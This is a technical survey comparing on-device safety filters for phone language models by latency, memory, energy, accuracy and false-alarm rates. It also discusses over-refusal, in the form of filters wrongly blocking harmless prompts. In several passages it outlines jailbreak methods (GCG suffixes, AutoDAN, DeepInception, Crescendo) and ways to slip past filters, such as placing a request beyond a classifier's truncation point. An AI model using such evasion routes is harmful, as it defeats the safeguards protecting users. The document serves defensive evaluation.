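At the NPU's measured speed, the larger guard would need about 4.5 seconds to check a 300-token prompt and another 7.6 seconds to check the exchange. The smaller guard would need about 0.6 seconds and 1 second for the same checks, and the input classifier less than a hundredth of a second. These estimates are rough, because a faster chip would shorten all the times and small filters often use a chip less efficiently than large models do. Researchers have also timed filters on real phones, which is better evidence.

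On the board's ordinary processor, the input classifier would still take only about 0.13 seconds, but the smaller guard would take almost ten seconds to check the prompt alone. The slower speed could matter to a phone maker that wants to run a filter in TrustZone, an isolated area of the chip that apps and even a compromised operating system can't enter. According to *FlexServe*, today's phones don't make the NPU available there. TrustZone also needs its memory in one unbroken block, and the board took 6.4 seconds to set aside 8 GB this way, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. *FlexServe* describes a design that avoids both problems and produced the first token ten times faster on average than a simple TrustZone design, though a filter of a few megabytes would hardly need it.

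Energy use depends on how long the processor works and how much power it draws. Suppose it draws 5 watts and the battery holds 19 watt-hours. At the board's speed, running the larger guard on fifty short exchanges a day would use about 4.4% of a full battery, and the smaller guard about 0.6%. Heat is harder to calculate. A phone has no fan, so it slows its processor when it gets too warm, and a filter may take longer after several minutes of use than on the first message. The protected model heats the same chip, so timing the filter alone would leave out the slowdown caused by that model.

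### What a cascade saves on a phone

If the first filter in a cascade passes on a share p of messages to the second, then

average operations = first filter + p × second filter

memory = first filter + second filter

Lowering the share p reduces average computation but not storage. If the 15-million-parameter classifier passes on 10% of messages to the 8-billion-parameter guard, average computation falls from 12.8 trillion operations to about 1.3 trillion, less than half of what the phone's model needs. The phone still has to store 4 GB of guard weights. With the smaller guard as the second stage, the average would be under 0.2 trillion operations, and the weights would take up a little over half a gigabyte.

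The average also doesn't show how uneven the delay is. Nine users in ten would notice nothing, but the tenth would wait for the full check, plus the time to load the guard if the phone doesn't keep it in memory.

The phone could keep the second filter in long-term storage, where 4 GB is only 3% of a 128 GB phone's capacity, and load it when needed. *FlexServe* compared permanently reserving TrustZone memory for a model with releasing it after each use. Permanently reserving 8 GB slowed a database running at the same time from about 1,546 transactions per second to 883. Releasing the memory after each use avoided this slowdown but made the wait for the first token 2.54 times as long. A second filter that runs a few times a day would add the loading delay almost every time.

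Alternatively, the phone could send suspicious messages to a second filter on a server. TrendForce reports that phone makers, short of memory, are already expanding services that rely more on the cloud. A server filter solves the storage problem, but it needs a connection and weakens privacy, the main reason for running a model locally. If the first filter passes on 10% of messages, about five of the fifty messages someone sends in a day would leave the phone. These would often be the ones the user most wants to keep private, such as a question about drugs or self-harm.

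When memory is short, a separate guard has one advantage over a probe, which is that a single guard could check several language models, whereas each model would need its own probe. *FlexServe* notes that some phone assistants use several models. Even then, the probes would take up far less space than the guard, at a fraction of a megabyte each.

### Asking the model several times

Some defences need no second model. They run variations of the same prompt through a model, and each run adds to the cost.

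SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The method works best against gibberish suffixes found by computer search, because they often stop working when a few of their characters change. The model can usually still answer an ordinary question that contains a few typing errors.

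Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt, a few more each time, and runs a safety check on each shortened version. If the check flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful question. Once the system has deleted those 20 tokens, only the original question is left, so the system rejects the prompt if the check flags that question on its own. This gives a mathematical guarantee against suffixes up to the maximum length the system erases, provided that it tries every length.

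*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) measured how many extra tokens these methods use on jailbreak prompts averaging about 290 tokens. SmoothLLM used 4,260 extra tokens per prompt with ten variations, and erase-and-check used about 9,000 with twenty. On the 3-billion-parameter phone model, processing those tokens would take about 26 trillion and 54 trillion operations, roughly 9 and 18 times as many as answering the question in the worked example. SmoothLLM would take twice as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter guard, but it would not need another 4 GB of weights.

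*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure for SmoothLLM, about five times the prompt's length in extra tokens. A 300-token prompt would then need 1,500 extra tokens and 9 trillion operations. The difference probably comes from the number of copies and whether the count includes the model's answers. The paper gives a figure of about twenty times the prompt's length for Gradient Cuff, which tests how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly.

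Li and colleagues also timed the methods on an A100, a data-centre processor. Running the variations together instead of one after another cut the delay from 4.2 seconds to 0.88 for erase-and-check, and from 2 seconds to 0.5 for SmoothLLM. The A100 had enough spare capacity to process many variations at once. A phone chip already busy with one prompt would gain less.

The computation erase-and-check needs depends heavily on which model does the checking. A 15-million-parameter classifier would need only 0.27 trillion operations to read the 9,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what the answer requires. But it would have to judge twenty versions of each prompt, and wrongly flagging any of them would block a harmless user, so the repeated checks can raise the false positive rate.

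In these tests, the defences that needed more computation did little or no better than a small classifier. Averaged over four attacks and three models, the attack success rate was 35% without a defence, 7% with SmoothLLM and 4% with erase-and-check. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, read each prompt once and reduced the rate to 6%. SmoothLLM also made the protected model worse at ordinary work, cutting GPT-4's average score on four sets of test questions from 69.7 to 58.0. The three protected models date from early 2024 or before, so newer models might give different results, but these results give little reason to put SmoothLLM on a phone.

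### When extra tokens are the wrong measure

Li and colleagues' own method, SecurityLingua, adds only 32 tokens. A small model marks each word of the prompt to keep or drop, which strips away a role-play story and leaves the request inside it. The system leaves the original prompt unchanged and adds the extracted request to the protected model's standing instructions, so that the model can identify what the user is really asking for.

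The 32 tokens do not include the small model's work in processing the whole prompt. If that model had 300 million parameters, it would need about 0.18 trillion operations for a 300-token prompt, and 0.6 GB of memory at 16 bits. That would still be far less computation than SmoothLLM needs, and it is consistent with the 25-millisecond delay that Li and colleagues measured on the A100. The attack success rate fell to 1%, the lowest in their comparison. But the method relies on the protected model to refuse once the request is clear, and the smallest protected model in the tests had 7 billion parameters.

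The comparison by Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. They list Llama Guard as adding no tokens, because the protected model reads nothing extra. They note in a separate column that it needs another model, and running that model takes the most operations in the worked example. Asking the protected model to judge its own reply adds about 40 tokens but needs no other model. On the phone, that would take about 0.24 trillion operations, much less than either guard. But this self-check caught almost no jailbreaks on the two Vicuna models they tested, possibly because those models did not understand the instruction.

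JBShield needs no extra tokens or second model. From small sets of harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts, it calculates two directions in the protected model's activations, one associated with harmful content and one with the jailbreak's pressure to comply. It compares a new prompt with both directions, using only the last token and one layer for each. For a model with a width of 3,072, this takes roughly 30,000 operations per prompt, and the stored directions and averages take up about 25 kilobytes. If the prompt matches both directions, JBShield strengthens the harmful-content direction and weakens the jailbreak direction while the model runs, which also takes a tiny amount of computation compared with running the model.

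A perplexity filter costs little too. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Ordinary sentences score low and random-looking suffixes score high, so the filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the score. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so it would need about 0.07 trillion operations for the 300-token prompt. The phone's own model could also calculate the score while processing the prompt, with little extra computation and no second set of weights.

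This would be one of the best filters for a phone if only resource use mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that it caught 95% of attacks translated into Zulu and between 33% and 85% of GCG's gibberish suffixes, depending on the model. It caught almost none of the jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, which read like normal text. It can also block harmless users whose text looks unusual. When Li and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with GPT-4, the system refused 18.6% of a set of school mathematics problems.

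## Filters timed on real phones

By the estimates above, a phone would take well under a second to run a small input classifier, and half a second to ten seconds to run a billion-parameter guard model, depending on the processor. Few researchers have checked such estimates on a phone. Two teams have timed chat filters on ordinary phones. A team at Meta tested a guard model of about a billion parameters, and a team at Texas A&M University tested a classifier about seventy times smaller. In November 2026 a third team timed a guard for assistants that operate the phone's apps.

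### Shrinking a guard model from 2.8 GB to 0.44 GB

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes fitting one of Meta's guard models into a phone's memory. The starting point was Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model with about 1.2 billion parameters. The phone software needs two copies of the table that links tokens to numbers, one for reading input and one for writing output, which raises the total to 1.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 GB.

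The researchers first removed the parts of the model that did the least. Each of its 16 layers updates a list of numbers for every token. They compared the numbers going into each layer with those coming out, because the model can do without a layer that hardly changes its input. Within the layers, they measured how strongly each neuron responded on average and cut the weakest. This reduced the model to 12 layers, with 6,400 neurons per layer instead of 8,192. It now had 1.12 billion parameters and took up 2.1 GB.

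Quantization saved the most. The method divides the weights of the main layers into groups of 256 and stores each weight w as a whole number between −8 and 7, which fits into 4 bits:

stored number = round(w ÷ s), where s = largest weight in the group ÷ 7.5

To use a weight, the phone multiplies the stored number by the group's scale, s. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, s is 0.02. A weight of 0.047 is then stored as 2, which the phone reads back as 0.04. Millions of small errors like this can change the guard's verdicts, so the researchers fine-tuned the model with the rounding applied, and the weights adjusted to it. The rounding cut the model to 0.9 GB. The table that converts input tokens to vectors held 23% of the weights, and rounding it without fine-tuning did almost no harm, so they rounded it too, which cut the model to 0.5 GB.

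The next reduction is possible only because a guard model needs far fewer output tokens than a chatbot. A Llama 3 model picks each token from a vocabulary of 128,000, and its last layer holds a separate set of weights for each one. Llama Guard writes only 20 different tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 for the categories of harm, and four for formatting. Deleting the weights for all other tokens reduced the last layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000 and saved 131 MB. The final model takes up 440 MB.

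Fedorov and colleagues used distillation to recover lost accuracy, training their filter to match the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. This raised the filter's F1 score by 1.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low.

These cuts also save computation. About 860 million weights remain, but about 260 million of them are in the table for reading tokens, which the guard only uses for lookups. It multiplies the other 600 million or so, which takes roughly 1.2 billion operations per token. In the earlier worked example, the guard would need a little under 1 trillion operations, about a third of what the phone's 3-billion-parameter model needs, compared with 59% for the uncut guard. The share also depends on the protected model. Alfarra and colleagues measured a doubling of computation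 with the smallest model they tested, while the same guard added 39% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

### Seconds to a verdict

Fedorov and colleagues ran the compressed guard on a Motorola Razr, using only the phone's CPU. The guard generated at least 30 tokens per second and produced its first token within 2.5 seconds.

For a guard, the 2.5-second wait before output begins matters much more than the speed of 30 tokens per second. The verdict comes at the start of the output, and naming the category of harm takes only a few more tokens, or about a tenth of a second. Nearly all the delay comes from processing the input text. Fedorov and colleagues do not give the length of that text, so their figure cannot be converted into a processing speed. A guard that checks the prompt and then the whole exchange has to process text twice, which could delay each message by five seconds.

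Reading speeds vary widely in other measurements. In the tests for *Nexus*, a POCO F6 phone running a 0.8-billion-parameter model read 60 to 74 tokens per second. At that rate, a guard would need about seven or eight seconds to read a 300-token prompt and a 200-token list of forbidden categories. In *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter guard read about 940 tokens per second on the NPU of a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip. The same check would then take about half a second. Whether a billion-parameter guard is tolerable on a phone may therefore depend mostly on whether it can use the NPU.

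Heat makes any single speed measurement doubtful. In one series of tests on the POCO F6, the model generated 26.0 tokens per second at the start and 15.4 when the researchers repeated the same test midway, although the battery had warmed only from about 39 to 41 °C. Fedorov and colleagues do not report a temperature for the Razr.

The POCO F6 also shows roughly how much memory a guard can have. The phone has 8 GB, but only 2.7 to 2.9 GB was free with other apps open. The Nexus app reserves 450 MB of that for the system, so it would not load a model that needed 2.5 GB. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and the compressed guard would together need 1.94 GB, not counting working memory, which would just about fit. The 2.8 GB guard that Fedorov and colleagues started from would not have fitted even by itself.

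### What the small guard gets wrong

Meta tested its guards on an in-house collection of conversations, labelled according to a standard list of hazards.

| Language | False positives, compressed guard | False positives, 8-billion guard | F1, compressed guard | F1, 8-billion guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.4% | 4.0% | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| French | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.873 | 0.943 |
| Spanish | 8.4% | 2.3% | 0.855 | 0.875 |
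| Hindi | 10.4% | 5.0% | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Italian | 11.1% | 3.8% | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| Portuguese | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Indonesian | 12.1% | 4.8% | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Vietnamese | 13.0% | 3.4% | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| German | 13.5% | 3.2% | 0.847 | 0.877 |

In English, the compressed guard wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless conversations as the 8-billion-parameter version. Starting from a smaller model reduced accuracy. Compression doesn't seem to have reduced it further, because the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter guard wrongly flagged slightly more harmless conversations, at 9.0%. Distillation probably made up for any accuracy lost in the cuts.

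The compressed guard was weaker in most other languages, and compression did make it worse there. Compression raised the false positive rate from 6.0% to 13.5% in German and from 1.2% to 7.2% in French. Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed guard equals or beats the uncompressed one on F1 in five of the eight other languages. Their results show this for only four, and the compressed guard did not have a lower false positive rate in any of the eight.

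These results are for ordinary harmful and harmless conversations. Fedorov and colleagues report no tests against jailbreaks and warn that attackers might be able to get around the guard.

Meta released this guard in 2024, and its main guard model has since grown to 12 billion parameters with *Llama Guard 4 12B*, released in April 2025, which can check images as well as text. Meta describes it as small enough for a single data-centre processor, but it would take up 6 GB even at 4 bits. For less powerful hardware, Meta's *Prompt Guard* page offers classifiers with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which look only for jailbreaks and injected instructions. The smaller one is close in size to the filter that the Texas team put on phones. Meta suggests it for developers who have limited computing power and only need English, and says it stops slightly fewer attacks than the larger one.

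### A classifier with 15 million parameters

Nakka and colleagues first tried keyword lists for LiteLMGuard, but these failed on requests phrased differently. They then trained seven small models to decide whether the phone's language model should answer a prompt. The best was a 15-million-parameter version of ELECTRA, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it.

GPT-4o generated all 2,440 training prompts. For each of 61 categories of harm, the researchers asked it for 20 questions it could answer and 20 it could not, so the classifier learned GPT-4o's stated limits. The harmless examples were mostly questions on sensitive subjects, with little of the everyday chat that a phone assistant gets. ELECTRA classified 97.75% of the test prompts correctly. Fine-tuning took at most half an hour on one graphics card, so retraining it for a new kind of attack would take little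 time or computing power.

The team put the classifier into an Android chat app and timed it on three phones.

| Phone | Processor | Average delay | Slowest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 12 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 132 to 143 ms | about 320 ms |
| Pixel 8 | Google Tensor G3 | about 155 ms | about 480 ms |
| Samsung S21 | Snapdragon 888 | 105 to 136 ms | about 215 ms |

The filter's overall average was about 135 milliseconds. Few users would notice this delay, since the model on a cool POCO F6 would write only three or four tokens in that time. The oldest phone, the Samsung, was often the fastest, which is encouraging for running such a filter on cheaper or older hardware.

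Prompt length made almost no difference to how long the classifier took. On the OnePlus, one set of plain requests took 135 ms on average, and the much longer AutoDAN versions took 134 ms. This may be because the app pads short prompts, and perhaps cuts long ones, to a fixed length. If it cuts them, an attacker could put the harmful request after the cut. ELECTRA models normally read at most 512 tokens at a time, so checking a 6,000-token document would take about twelve passes, or around 1.6 seconds.

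A text classifier on a phone can be faster still. iPhones use them to sort text messages, and *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis, timed one at 13.1 ms for an ordinary message. A phishing message took 31.1 ms, or 52.0 ms after the researchers added invisible characters to it. Loading a classifier for the first time took up to 384 ms. These classifiers do similar work to jailbreak filters, though they are not built to catch jailbreaks.

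### How much LiteLMGuard stopped

Nakka and colleagues protected seven models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters: Gemma, Gemma-2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5 mini, RedPajama, Llama-3.2 and InternLM-2.5. They took 170 harmful requests from two public collections and sent each one plainly, as an AutoDAN jailbreak, and as a DeepInception jailbreak, which asks the model to imagine nested stories. All the models were quantized, which can weaken a model's own refusals. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 answered more than 80% of the requests even when they were sent plainly.

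The filter reduced unsafe answers by at least 87% on average, where

reduction = 1 − (unsafe answers with the filter ÷ unsafe answers without it)

If a model gave 80 unsafe answers without the filter and 10 with it, the reduction would be 87.5%. The filter blocked every DeepInception prompt. Overall, the classifier recognized about 94% of the harmful prompts. It was about four points behind Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, and ahead of three versions of Llama Guard that are hundreds of times larger than the classifier.

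This is not strong evidence that a tiny filter can work, because every prompt in the comparison was harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the ranking may favour whichever filter blocks prompts most readily. To compare the filters fairly, the researchers would have had to set them all to the same false positive rate on harmless prompts, as Cunningham and colleagues did with Anthropic's filters.

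The attacks were also easier to detect than they might have been, because AutoDAN and DeepInception are designed to fool the model that answers, and nobody adapted them to fool the classifier. DeepInception puts every request into much the same story, so the classifier may have learned to react to the story. It would then also block a harmless request for a story within a story, and miss a harmful request framed differently.

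LiteLMGuard reads only the prompt, so it cannot catch a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent, or a reply written in a code the user set up earlier. A multi-turn attack such as Crescendo would be a natural way to get past it. An exchange classifier would have a better chance against all of these.

A smaller problem is that the automatic judge looked for refusals and counted other replies as unsafe, even if they were useless to an attacker. The figures for unsafe answers therefore probably overstate how dangerous the unprotected models were.

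Some of these limits matter less for the threat Nakka and colleagues considered, in which someone publishes a tampered model that behaves well at full precision but loses its safeguards once quantized. An ordinary user downloads it and asks harmful questions in plain words. A separate filter still works in that case, because the tampering doesn't affect the filter and the user isn't trying to evade it. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier doesn't keep learning after release and may misjudge prompts unlike those it was trained on.

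### Checking an agent's actions

A phone assistant that can tap buttons needs a different kind of check, because its actions may be harmful even when no text is. Zhang, Li and Chen trained guards with 1.6 and 2 billion parameters to approve or block each action. The guard sees the current screen, up to three earlier steps, and its own running notes on what the user has authorized. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send money to a number given in a WhatsApp message, and the assistant selects a different recipient. The notes still contain the right number, so the guard can block the transfer before the assistant presses "Confirm".

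On the Snapdragon 8 Elite, the 2-billion-parameter guard took a median of 4.7 seconds to check each action at 4 bits, and one check in ten took more than 7.4 seconds. It spent about half of this time reading and half writing a short explanation. A guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" would not need to write the explanation. At the mean of 5.07 seconds per check, the guard would add over a minute and a half to a task with 20 actions. The researchers ran it on a Qualcomm reference device that they accessed remotely, so a phone in everyday use might be slower.

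Using a server was no faster. When the same device sent the screens to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the median time was 5.1 seconds, including time on the network. But Gemini was more accurate. It blocked 95.5% of the harmful actions at the moment they would have taken effect, compared with 71.4% for the guard on the phone, and wrongly interrupted 7.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 14.3%. Zhang, Li and Chen also report that a version of their guard with further training blocked 76.2% of the harmful actions, but they did not time that version on the device.

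The guard blocked 72.8% of the harmful actions at 16 bits, only slightly more than at 4 bits, so quantization barely reduced its effectiveness. Memory is a harder limit, because the guard's process needed up to 3.7 GB, more than was free on the POCO F6. The 1.6-billion-parameter guard needed only 1.1 GB and took 5.6 seconds.

In a test with hostile content on the screen, the version with further training reduced the number of fully successful attacks across 110 tasks from 13 to 3. The assistant also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because it could continue the user's request after a block. However, the assistant had 27 billion parameters, far more than a phone can run.

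### False alarms in a day

Suppose someone sends an assistant fifty harmless messages a day, and the filter wrongly flags the same share of them as in testing.

| Filter | False positive rate on its test set | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters, English | 4.0% | 2 |
| Compressed Llama Guard, English | 8.4% | 4.2 |
| Compressed Llama Guard, German | 13.5% | 6.8 |

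Most people would soon switch off a filter that interrupted them four times a day. A guard that checks both the prompt and the exchange has two chances to make a mistake, so it could interrupt them more often. The agent's guard would interrupt about one or two of every ten harmless tasks.

The figure for LiteLMGuard is uncertain, partly because Nakka and colleagues do not define which mistakes count as false positives. If 2.9% is the share of harmful prompts that the filter let through, then it blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts, the other published error rate, or 0.8 false alarms a day. The test was also small. The published percentages fit a test set of 488 prompts, with seven mistakes among 240 prompts of one kind and four among 248 of the other. Seven mistakes in 240 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%.

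The phone filters' false positive rates are much higher than the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's latest filter flagged, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Unlike a false positive rate, a production refusal rate is a share of all messages, including harmful ones that the filter was right to stop. Anthropic's filter also screens for only a few kinds of weapons, whereas Llama Guard covers more than a dozen subjects, including hate, sexual content and medical advice.

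The choice of messages probably matters most. Test sets tend to contain harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, while real users mostly ask about other things. Meta's own figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 show how much the test can change the result. The model's false positive rate was 4.0% in English in the 2024 tests. In a later in-house test it was about 14%, based on Meta's statement that Llama Guard 4's rate of 11% was three points lower. The later test covered only replies and weighted each category of harm equally.

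Alfarra and colleagues measured refusals on 2,000 safe prompts from BeaverTails, a collection made for safety research. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 27% of them with no filter. Adding the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard raised this to 36%, so the guard blocked about one in eight of the prompts that the model would have answered. The learned vectors they propose in place of the guard also led to a 36% refusal rate. The vectors affect the model's answers too, whereas a guard leaves the answers it approves unchanged. On a Snapdragon phone, the model fully followed the instructions in 53.5% of test prompts with the vectors, down from 58.4% without them.

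A made-up example shows how a poor test result could still mean a tolerable filter. Suppose one message in fifty touches on a sensitive subject, and the filter wrongly flags 8.4% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be

0.02 × 8.4% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%

or about one false alarm a week for someone who sends fifty messages a day. Nobody has published the real mix for a filter on phones. Anthropic could measure its refusal rate because the traffic passes through its own servers. A phone maker could have phones count their alarms and report only the totals, but the totals would not show which alarms were false.

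## Laboratory tests of smaller and built-in filters

Most filters designed for weak hardware have not been tested on a phone in published work. Their developers tested them on data-centre processors or desktop computers. These tests are a poor guide to a filter's speed on a phone, but they show how much accuracy it loses when it is made smaller. Some of the filters are small, separate classifiers, while others are built into the protected model and reuse its weights or computation.

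### Distilling an 8-billion-parameter guard

At the Brazilian company Quickium, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into six much smaller classifiers:

1. The large guard labelled about 97,000 prompts from public collections as safe or as one of seven kinds of harm. This took about eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.
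2. The researchers corrected two blind spots. The guard often missed personal data, and it called some prompts safe although they came from collections of purely harmful requests.
3. They trained the small classifiers, or students, to reproduce the corrected labels.

Two thirds of the prompts were safe, and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so a student could score well by ignoring self-harm altogether. To prevent this, the researchers gave examples of each harm extra weight in training:

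weight = √(prompts without this harm ÷ prompts with it), up to a maximum of 12

For self-harm, this is about 8.6. Removing the weights from one of the smallest students reduced the share of harmful prompts it caught from 49% to 26%.

The test set had 6,361 prompts that the large guard had not labelled. Of these, 600 were harmless, many of them chosen because they looked harmful. The times are for a six-core desktop processor.

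| Filter | Parameters | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 4.8% | 73.6% | – |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller version | 1 billion | 11.5% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5, a generative model | 0.5 billion | 3.8% | 70.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT, an encoder | 66 million | 10.3% | 77.1% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM, an encoder | 22 million | 20.7% | – | 8 ms |
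| Word-frequency model | – | 25.2% | – | 1 ms |

An encoder is a language model that reads a text and outputs scores, whereas a generative model writes its verdict as text. The 3.8% false alarm rate and the 24 ms in the paper's abstract come from different student models. The 3.8% comes from a student at full precision. Even when quantized to 8 bits, which made it worse at naming the kind of harm, that student took five times as long as the 24 ms one.

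The student's lead over its teacher is also tiny, at six prompts out of 600, which could be chance. The student caught fewer harmful prompts too, so it may just flag less of everything. Its lead over the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard is much more convincing, because it raised a third as many false alarms at half the size. DistilBERT caught more harmful prompts than the teacher but raised twice as many false alarms. All the filters used the same threshold of 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show which would catch the most harmful prompts at an equal false alarm rate.

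Even the teacher model missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts. The tests also do not measure protection against jailbreaks, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues excluded as a separate problem that needs its own models. Some test prompts use hostile phrasing, but the student models never learned to recognize jailbreaks as such.

The desktop times don't predict phone times either. MiniLM took 8 ms on a desktop, while the somewhat smaller classifier in LiteLMGuard took about 135 ms on real phones, roughly 18 times as long. If the same ratio held for the other students, DistilBERT would need over 0.4 seconds on a phone and the generative student more than two seconds. These estimates could be far too high, because some of the gap may come from LiteLMGuard's app rather than the phones' processors.

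### The small open guards of 2025 and 2026

Developers have released several other guards with well under a billion parameters. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of possible labels followed by the text to check. The encoder processes both together, and a small classifier then scores every label at once. A single pass can therefore judge the prompt and the reply, name any of 14 kinds of harm, and identify 11 jailbreak strategies.

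Guards of this size score nearly as well as much larger ones on public test collections. The table gives average F1 scores. The two guards were evaluated on different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Small guard and test | Weights at 4 bits | Small guard's F1 | Larger guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard (0.3 billion), prompts | 0.15 GB | 87.7 | 88.7 (Qwen3Guard, 8 billion) |
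| GLiGuard (0.3 billion), replies | 0.15 GB | 82.7 | 84.1 (Qwen3Guard, 8 billion) |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion), prompts in many languages | 0.3 GB | 79.3 | 80.6 (NemotronReasoning, 4 billion) |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion), replies in many languages | 0.3 GB | 77.3 | 77.6 (NemotronReasoning, 4 billion) |

GLiGuard also averaged higher than Meta's Llama Guard 4, which is 40 times as large and scored 82.5 on prompts and 70.8 on replies. But it did worse than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on XSTest, which mixes harmful material with harmless material that resembles it. GLiGuard scored 74.3 and Qwen3Guard 92.1. Zaratiana and colleagues list harmless trigger words and harmful requests framed as role-play among the unsolved problems.

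The scored version of GLiGuard did not use its jailbreak labels. Blocking every prompt that received one raised the F1 score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 95.8 to 98.5, but lowered it from 73.0 to 70.3 on a set of prompts from OpenAI, many of which are ambiguous. Using the harm labels without the jailbreak labels gave the best average.

On an A100, GLiGuard took 26 ms to check 64 tokens and 73 ms to check 1,024. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 and 486 ms for the same lengths. Much of the difference arises because Qwen3Guard generates several tokens of structured text. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took only 85 ms for 64 tokens because it generates a single "Yes" or "No".

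*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents a smaller guard in versions with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. On one collection of prompts, the two larger versions performed about as well as WildGuard, which has several billion parameters and an F1 score of 88.9. The paper reports that the smallest version did well while Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 did poorly. The comparison is slightly unfair because Meta built Prompt Guard to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, while these tests measure how well guards identify harmful prompts.

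*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that its 0.6-billion-parameter guard had the second-highest average score on prompts in its comparison, behind an 8-billion-parameter guard from the same family. Several guards with 4 billion parameters scored lower.

A guard's settings can matter more than its size. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its strict setting treats controversial text as unsafe. Switching the 0.6-billion-parameter version from loose to strict raised its average F1 score on multilingual prompts from 61.0 to 79.3. In the Chinese tests of *CHILLGuard* (2026), the same switch raised the average for one group of harms from 49 to 76. CHILLGuard, a 1.7-billion-parameter guard trained for Chinese, reached 82. F1 scores don't show how many more harmless messages the strict setting would block in everyday use, where harmful messages are much rarer than in a test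 collection.

A guard model can score well on harmful text and still be vulnerable to attack. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues confirmed on three public collections that jailbreaks also work on guard models, and they added small extra layers to make the guards more resistant.

### LoRA-Guard: using the protected model as its own guard

A separate guard model must be trained to process language, which the protected model can already do. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024), from Samsung's research institute in Britain, avoids this duplication by adding a small set of weights that turns the protected model into a guard when needed.

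They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights. LoRA leaves such a table W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

adapted weights = W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling number. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, the two together hold only 65,536. Adapting two tables in each of the model's 32 layers takes 4.2 million weights, compared with 6.7 billion for the original Llama Guard.

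The system works in two modes:

1. To answer the user, the phone ignores the added weights and runs the original model, so the quality of the answers cannot suffer.
2. To check a prompt, a reply or both, it switches the added weights on and runs the text through the model again. A small output layer, which replaces the one that picks the next word, turns the result into a probability of harm.

The researchers trained and tested the filter mainly on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real exchanges with a chatbot, including some jailbreaks. They used half of the exchanges for testing. The filter caught 90% of the toxic exchanges with both TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With TinyLlama, 69% of its alarms were correct, compared with 78% with Llama 3. The added weights for TinyLlama take up about 9 MB at 16 bits. Across all the experiments, the filter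 added 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights than a separate Llama Guard has.

Elesedy and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, and the rate depends on how many exchanges were toxic. If 100 out of 1,500 were, the TinyLlama filter would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 40 of the other 1,400, a false positive rate of roughly 3%.

The TinyLlama filter did much worse on ToxicChat when it was trained on 1,004 prompts from OpenAI's collection instead. It caught only 32% of the toxic exchanges, and about four in five of its alarms were false. However, it lost little accuracy when trained on ToxicChat and tested on OpenAI's prompts. The researchers suggest that ToxicChat's jailbreaks may explain part of the difference. If so, a filter trained only on plainly harmful text would protect poorly against jailbreaks.

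LoRA-Guard saves memory but hardly any computation, because every check is another pass through the whole protected model. In the earlier example with a 3-billion-parameter phone model, checking the prompt and then the prompt and response together would take 4.8 trillion operations, or 3 trillion if the phone stored and reused its processing of the prompt. A separate guard with 1.1 billion parameters would need 1.8 trillion for the same two checks. LoRA-Guard therefore suits phones that are short of memory, provided users can tolerate a delay. The paper reports no timings on a phone.

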